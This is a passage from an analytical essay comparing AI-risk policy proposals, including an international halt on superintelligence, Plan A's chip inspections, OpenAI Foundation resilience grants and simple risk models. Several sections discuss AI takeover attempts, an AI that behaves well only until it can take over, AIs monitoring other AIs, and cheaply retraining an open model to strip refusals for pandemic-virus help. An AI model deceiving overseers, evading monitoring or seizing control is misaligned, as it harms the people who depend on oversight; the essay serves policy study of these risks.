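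He would also support public AI projects and require AI companies to be more open about what they do. He would tolerate open models, but he doesn't want to speed up frontier AI just because the result is open. He opposes having one dominant AI, so he rejects the idea that the United States must beat China and the common advice that well-meaning people should join a leading company to help it win.

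These policies depend on different premises. Slowing AI development helps if people would use the extra time well, whichever camp is right about defenses. Tolerating open models and rival companies makes sense only if the rivals stay close behind the leader and some of their AIs are trustworthy. Buterin's rule of protecting potential victims instead of hunting down attackers works only if people can afford protection against every serious threat.

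This rule was perhaps the only item on the list that Kokotajlo disagreed with. He thinks people sometimes have to stop the attacker and should decide case by case. In *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, he wrote that he wants governments to regulate the development of superintelligence jointly, in an arrangement he compares to the UN Security Council. He thinks this could work even if attack generally beats defense, as he believes it does for AI. Noah Weinberger, a political science student, replied that the Council's five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto whatever they dislike, so a binding global treaty is far off.

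Stopping attackers need not involve a central security system, which Buterin fears a powerful AI could take over. Inspectors can make it hard to build a dangerous AI by tracking chips, and they don't need a powerful AI of their own to do so. Buterin's hardware treaty is a measure of this kind.

### A halt that could last decades

Researchers at MIRI want to go much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026 conference paper) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence, potentially for decades. The agreement would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require official approval and monitoring above 10^22. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. Nobody could keep more than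 16 high-end AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. People could keep using existing AI.

The coalition would also ban research that advances AI toward superintelligence, because the computing power needed to reach a given ability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a training run just within the limit could match DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months of further research. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think governments could check compliance because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

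They call building defenses a noble aim but expect it to fail. They argue that AI will probably make some attacks cheap and infeasible to defend against, possibly including biological weapons. Defense may eventually win in software, but AI will probably be able to attack critical systems before anyone has secured them. A superintelligence might also invent new classes of weapons.

The backlog of unpatched flaws in 2026 supports the point about software. The other claims are harder to assess. The paper calls it "overwhelmingly likely" that at least one technology will be both catastrophic and too hard to defend against, but gives only examples and no estimate. Even such a technology need not be fatal if people can keep attackers from getting the materials or laboratories it requires.

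The halt also depends on the American and Chinese governments worrying enough about superintelligence to agree to it, and Scher and colleagues concede that neither does at present. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. If a country broke the rules, the coalition would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate from there.

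### Plan A

In July 2026 the group behind AI 2027 published a plan of its own, known as Plan A. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is another story, but its authors call this one a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, gives its four principles:

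- Both countries ban the rapid progress that would come from letting AI automate AI research.
- Companies publish how they train their frontier models, while their customers' conversations stay private.
- Several companies in several countries reach similar levels of ability.
- Progress stays reversible. If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the data centers that the other has built since it began. To make that possible without a war, the United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada.

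Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the plan, explains the details in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Both governments would send nearly all AI chips to data centers that the other can inspect. The plan estimates that about 98.5 percent of existing chips would be found, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In the mid-2030s, developers would pause at AIs about as capable as the best human experts. They would keep these AIs in guarded data centers, have AIs from other companies and countries monitor them, and have them work on alignment.

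Alexander gives several reasons not to wait much longer than that. Arms agreements break down, as the American-Russian nuclear treaties did after a few decades and the 2015 Iran deal did after barely two years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, and once a university's computers could train a dangerous AI, neither country could verify that the other was complying. Wars and engineered pandemics would also remain possible during a pause. Stronger defenses against disease would reduce the pandemic risk, making a long pause less dangerous.

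According to *Additional research for Plan A*, Tom Davidson objects that before 2040 the plan builds up "dry tinder", meaning computing power that developers could quickly redirect into a race if the rules failed. The post suggests limiting the supply of computing power instead, which would also be easier to enforce.

Séb Krier, who has worked for the British government, objects to planning on this scale. He prefers that societies handle technology by trial and error, as they usually do, except for a few risks such as biosecurity. He also thinks the plan would give states the tools of repression. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that ten more years would allow much more trial and error, and that the US government can already see what goes on in data centers if it wants to. The first answer is good as long as the agreement lasts. The second does less to reassure people who think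 the government already has too much power.

The authors put the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo cites roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if they do. By these figures, there is at least an 80 percent chance that people will need something other than Plan A, which is a strong reason to build defenses that don't depend on a treaty.

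### The OpenAI Foundation's resilience money

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, may be the largest new source of money for resilience. Its chair, Bret Taylor, announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (March 2026) that it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the next year on curing diseases, jobs, AI resilience and community programs. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the resilience program, later wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants. The Foundation has also promised $25 billion over the coming years for resilience and curing diseases, but neither announcement gives the split.

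Zaremba lists four areas: engineered pandemics, the security of critical systems, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. The first two address gaps that earlier evidence revealed. The Foundation wants biological defenses that work against any pathogen, including protective equipment and indoor air cleaning, and it plans to help organizations that cannot afford good cybersecurity. But $130 million is small for such work, about an eighth of BARDA's annual budget.

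Zaremba's "resilience" includes alignment research, so his program doesn't treat resilience as a replacement for alignment. He writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended primarily on solving alignment, which he now considers "only one part of the puzzle". His examples are fire and electricity, which became safer as people added hydrants, circuit breakers and building codes. Those societies could learn from burned cities and electrocuted workers, but Yudkowsky expects such learning to be impossible with superintelligence. Zaremba also points out that fire safety took millennia to develop, while society has only years to make AI safe.

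The Foundation is an awkward funder for some of this work because it would be paying independent institutions to evaluate AI models while controlling a company that builds them. It also has a limited record as a grantmaker. According to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*, the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, when OpenAI moved its operations into a for-profit company.

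### When the AI obeys

Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that societies need resilience even if alignment succeeds. He imagines a doomsday cult member asking a superintelligence for a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola. An AI that did what its user wanted would help. A company can train its AI to refuse, but armies will want versions without such limits, and other people can remove them. Nielsen cites work by Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who retrained an open model for only a few hundred dollars and made it far more helpful to somebody making a pandemic virus.

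Such users exist. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo recruited more than 10,000 people, and some of its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse. By one historian's account, police found enough sarin nerve gas to kill over four million people.

Nielsen's deeper worry is that nature may contain a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology that could end humanity. Philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a similar idea the vulnerable world hypothesis. If such recipes exist, a superintelligence would make them much easier to find, whoever controlled it. On this view, safety depends on the world around an AI as well as on the AI itself.

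This is a persuasive case that alignment is not enough, but it gives weaker support to the claim that resilience would be enough. Nielsen concedes that failing to defend a single domain could be disastrous. He also notes that defense can be expensive. In 2014 the United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection and still lost $55 billion to fire. People might have to control who can use the most powerful AIs to defend against a true recipe for ruin.

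Nielsen also argues that alignment work can add to the danger. The technique that made ChatGPT polite, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as alignment research. It also helped make ChatGPT a huge success and start the race toward superintelligence. He therefore suggests asking whether a piece of work makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens governance and defenses elsewhere. Steven Byrnes replied that if a single superintelligence is going to end up in charge, its alignment is what matters. Nielsen answered that companies will always pay for alignment because it sells products. But selling products requires AIs that behave acceptably for customers, and companies have less commercial reason to pay for detecting an AI that behaves well only until it can take over.

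### Three choices that depend on the premises

The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* sorts its scenarios by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or several dominate. Policy also depends on whether attack or defense has the advantage. The entries in this table are inferred from both camps' arguments, and neither camp has published them as its own positions.

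| Conditions | Open or closed weights | One project or several | The next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff, defense favored | Open, after a delay for patching | Several | Defenses, especially for hospitals and utilities that cannot pay for them |
| Slow takeoff, attack favored | Closed for models with dangerous abilities, open for the rest | A few, under common rules and inspection | Alignment, and preventing attacks, for example by screening DNA orders |
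| Fast takeoff, defense favored | Immediate access for trusted defenders, because public release may come too late | Several, within about three months of one another | Physical defenses that people can install before the takeoff, and tests of alignment |
| Fast takeoff, attack favored | Closed, though this does not protect people from the developer's own AI | None, or one under international supervision | Verifying a halt, and alignment research during it |

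**Open or closed weights.** Open models let more people build defenses, and a personal AI that runs on its owner's device needs weights the owner can download. They also give attackers the same abilities, without safeguards that anyone can enforce. Krier says that Plan A would ban open weights even though companies would have to publish their algorithms. A company that withholds a model's weights now can release them next year, but it can't recall them once they are out. When nobody knows which row of the table applies, that favors waiting some months to release the weights of models with new and dangerous abilities, though the delay achieves little unless defenders use it.

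A single AI project has no rivals to race, so it can spend more time on alignment than several competing projects can. Suppose a single project has a 10 percent chance of building a misaligned AI, while five competing projects rush and each have an independent 20 percent chance. If one misaligned AI is enough to cause disaster, the risk is 10 percent with one project and 67 percent with five. If one aligned AI can restrain all the others, disaster happens with five projects only when all five AIs are misaligned, a 0.03 percent chance. But if half of each project's risk comes from a flaw they all share, that chance rises to about 10 percent, roughly the same as with a single project.

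Better rules might reduce the danger of a single project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a team separate from the risk managers estimate the probability of catastrophe at every checkpoint. It also recommends plans for responding to theft of the model and to an internal power grab. These measures don't address Buterin's main concern, that there would be no second AI able to resist the first. Kokotajlo also opposes building one dominant AI, and Plan A keeps several companies at the frontier.

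In the simplest version of the earlier model, the risk is the chance of misalignment multiplied by the chance that defenses fail. If these are 20 and 80 percent, the risk is 16 percent. Cutting the chance of misalignment to 18 percent lowers the risk to 14.4 percent. To do as well, defenders would have to cut their chance of failure from 80 to 72 percent. At these levels, reducing the chance of misalignment by one percentage point lowers the risk as much as reducing the chance of defensive failure by four. If misalignment is 80 percent likely instead, a one-point reduction in either lowers the risk by the same amount. People who are pessimistic about alignment should therefore value a given improvement in defense more highly. Yudkowsky doesn't, because he thinks no amount of money would make the defenses work against a superintelligence.

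The calculation leaves out misuse, which defenses help against even if every AI is aligned. It also leaves out how much others already spend. AI companies pay for some alignment research to make their products work, but few customers pay for clean air in care homes, so an outside donor may do more good by funding defense.

### Whether defenses make people careless

Visible defenses could make developers and governments less careful about alignment, much as insurance might make a driver less careful. This is called moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when something protects you from the consequences.

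The ten-generation model shows when this would do harm. With no defenses and a 0.1 percent chance of a takeover attempt in each generation, the total risk is about 1 percent. Suppose society builds defenses that stop nine out of ten attempts by the first nine generations, but none by the last. If nobody relaxes, the total falls to 0.19 percent. If developers become careless and the chance of an attempt rises to 1 percent per generation, the total is 1.9 percent, almost twice the risk without defenses. The danger is that developers relax because the defenses worked against early AIs, which is little evidence that they will work against the last one.

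There is only indirect evidence of what developers would do if the whole society had strong defenses. Nielsen's account of ChatGPT suggests that a safety technique can speed up development, but that technique came from alignment, not defense, and the race might have started anyway. The Hugging Face attack is a closer example, since OpenAI had relied on isolation in place of many of its usual safeguards. But OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training, even though Hugging Face had recovered quickly.

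Confidence in alignment can also make people careless, as happens to the leaders in AI 2027. Regulators could limit both kinds of carelessness by setting separate requirements. Developers would have to meet the same alignment standard no matter how good the vaccines were, at least for AIs that might overcome the defenses. Governments would keep buying respirators even when the latest model did well on its alignment tests.

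### What both camps could support now

Buterin, Kokotajlo's group and the MIRI researchers all want to slow the most dangerous AI development, partly by controlling advanced chips, and none of them wants a race between the United States and China. Work on these controls can begin before any treaty. Alexander estimates that the technology for inspecting data centers would take one to two years to develop, and the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, according to 80,000 Hours. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese developers rely heavily on American progress.

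They also agree that AI companies should reveal more. Even Krier accepts that governments could demand a lot of transparency. Kokotajlo's interim proposals include protection for whistleblowers and a rule that companies use, for example, at least 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers rather than for research and development. Scher and colleagues would start with transparency and confidence-building measures and work up to the full halt.

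Physical defenses against disease should also be uncontroversial. They help if AI progress is slow, help against human attackers if AI is aligned, and make a long halt easier to sustain. MIRI's researchers would object only if governments treated these defenses as a reason to keep building stronger AI.

The proposals otherwise agree, but they differ on how long to stop and what to publish. Buterin's emergency cut in computing power would last a year or two. Plan A would delay superintelligence by about ten years, and Scher and colleagues want to be prepared for a halt lasting decades. Under Plan A, companies would publish their training methods so that outsiders could check them and competitors could catch up. Scher and colleagues would stop much of the research behind those methods, because a sufficiently efficient algorithm would let people train dangerous AI on computers that inspectors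 don't monitor.
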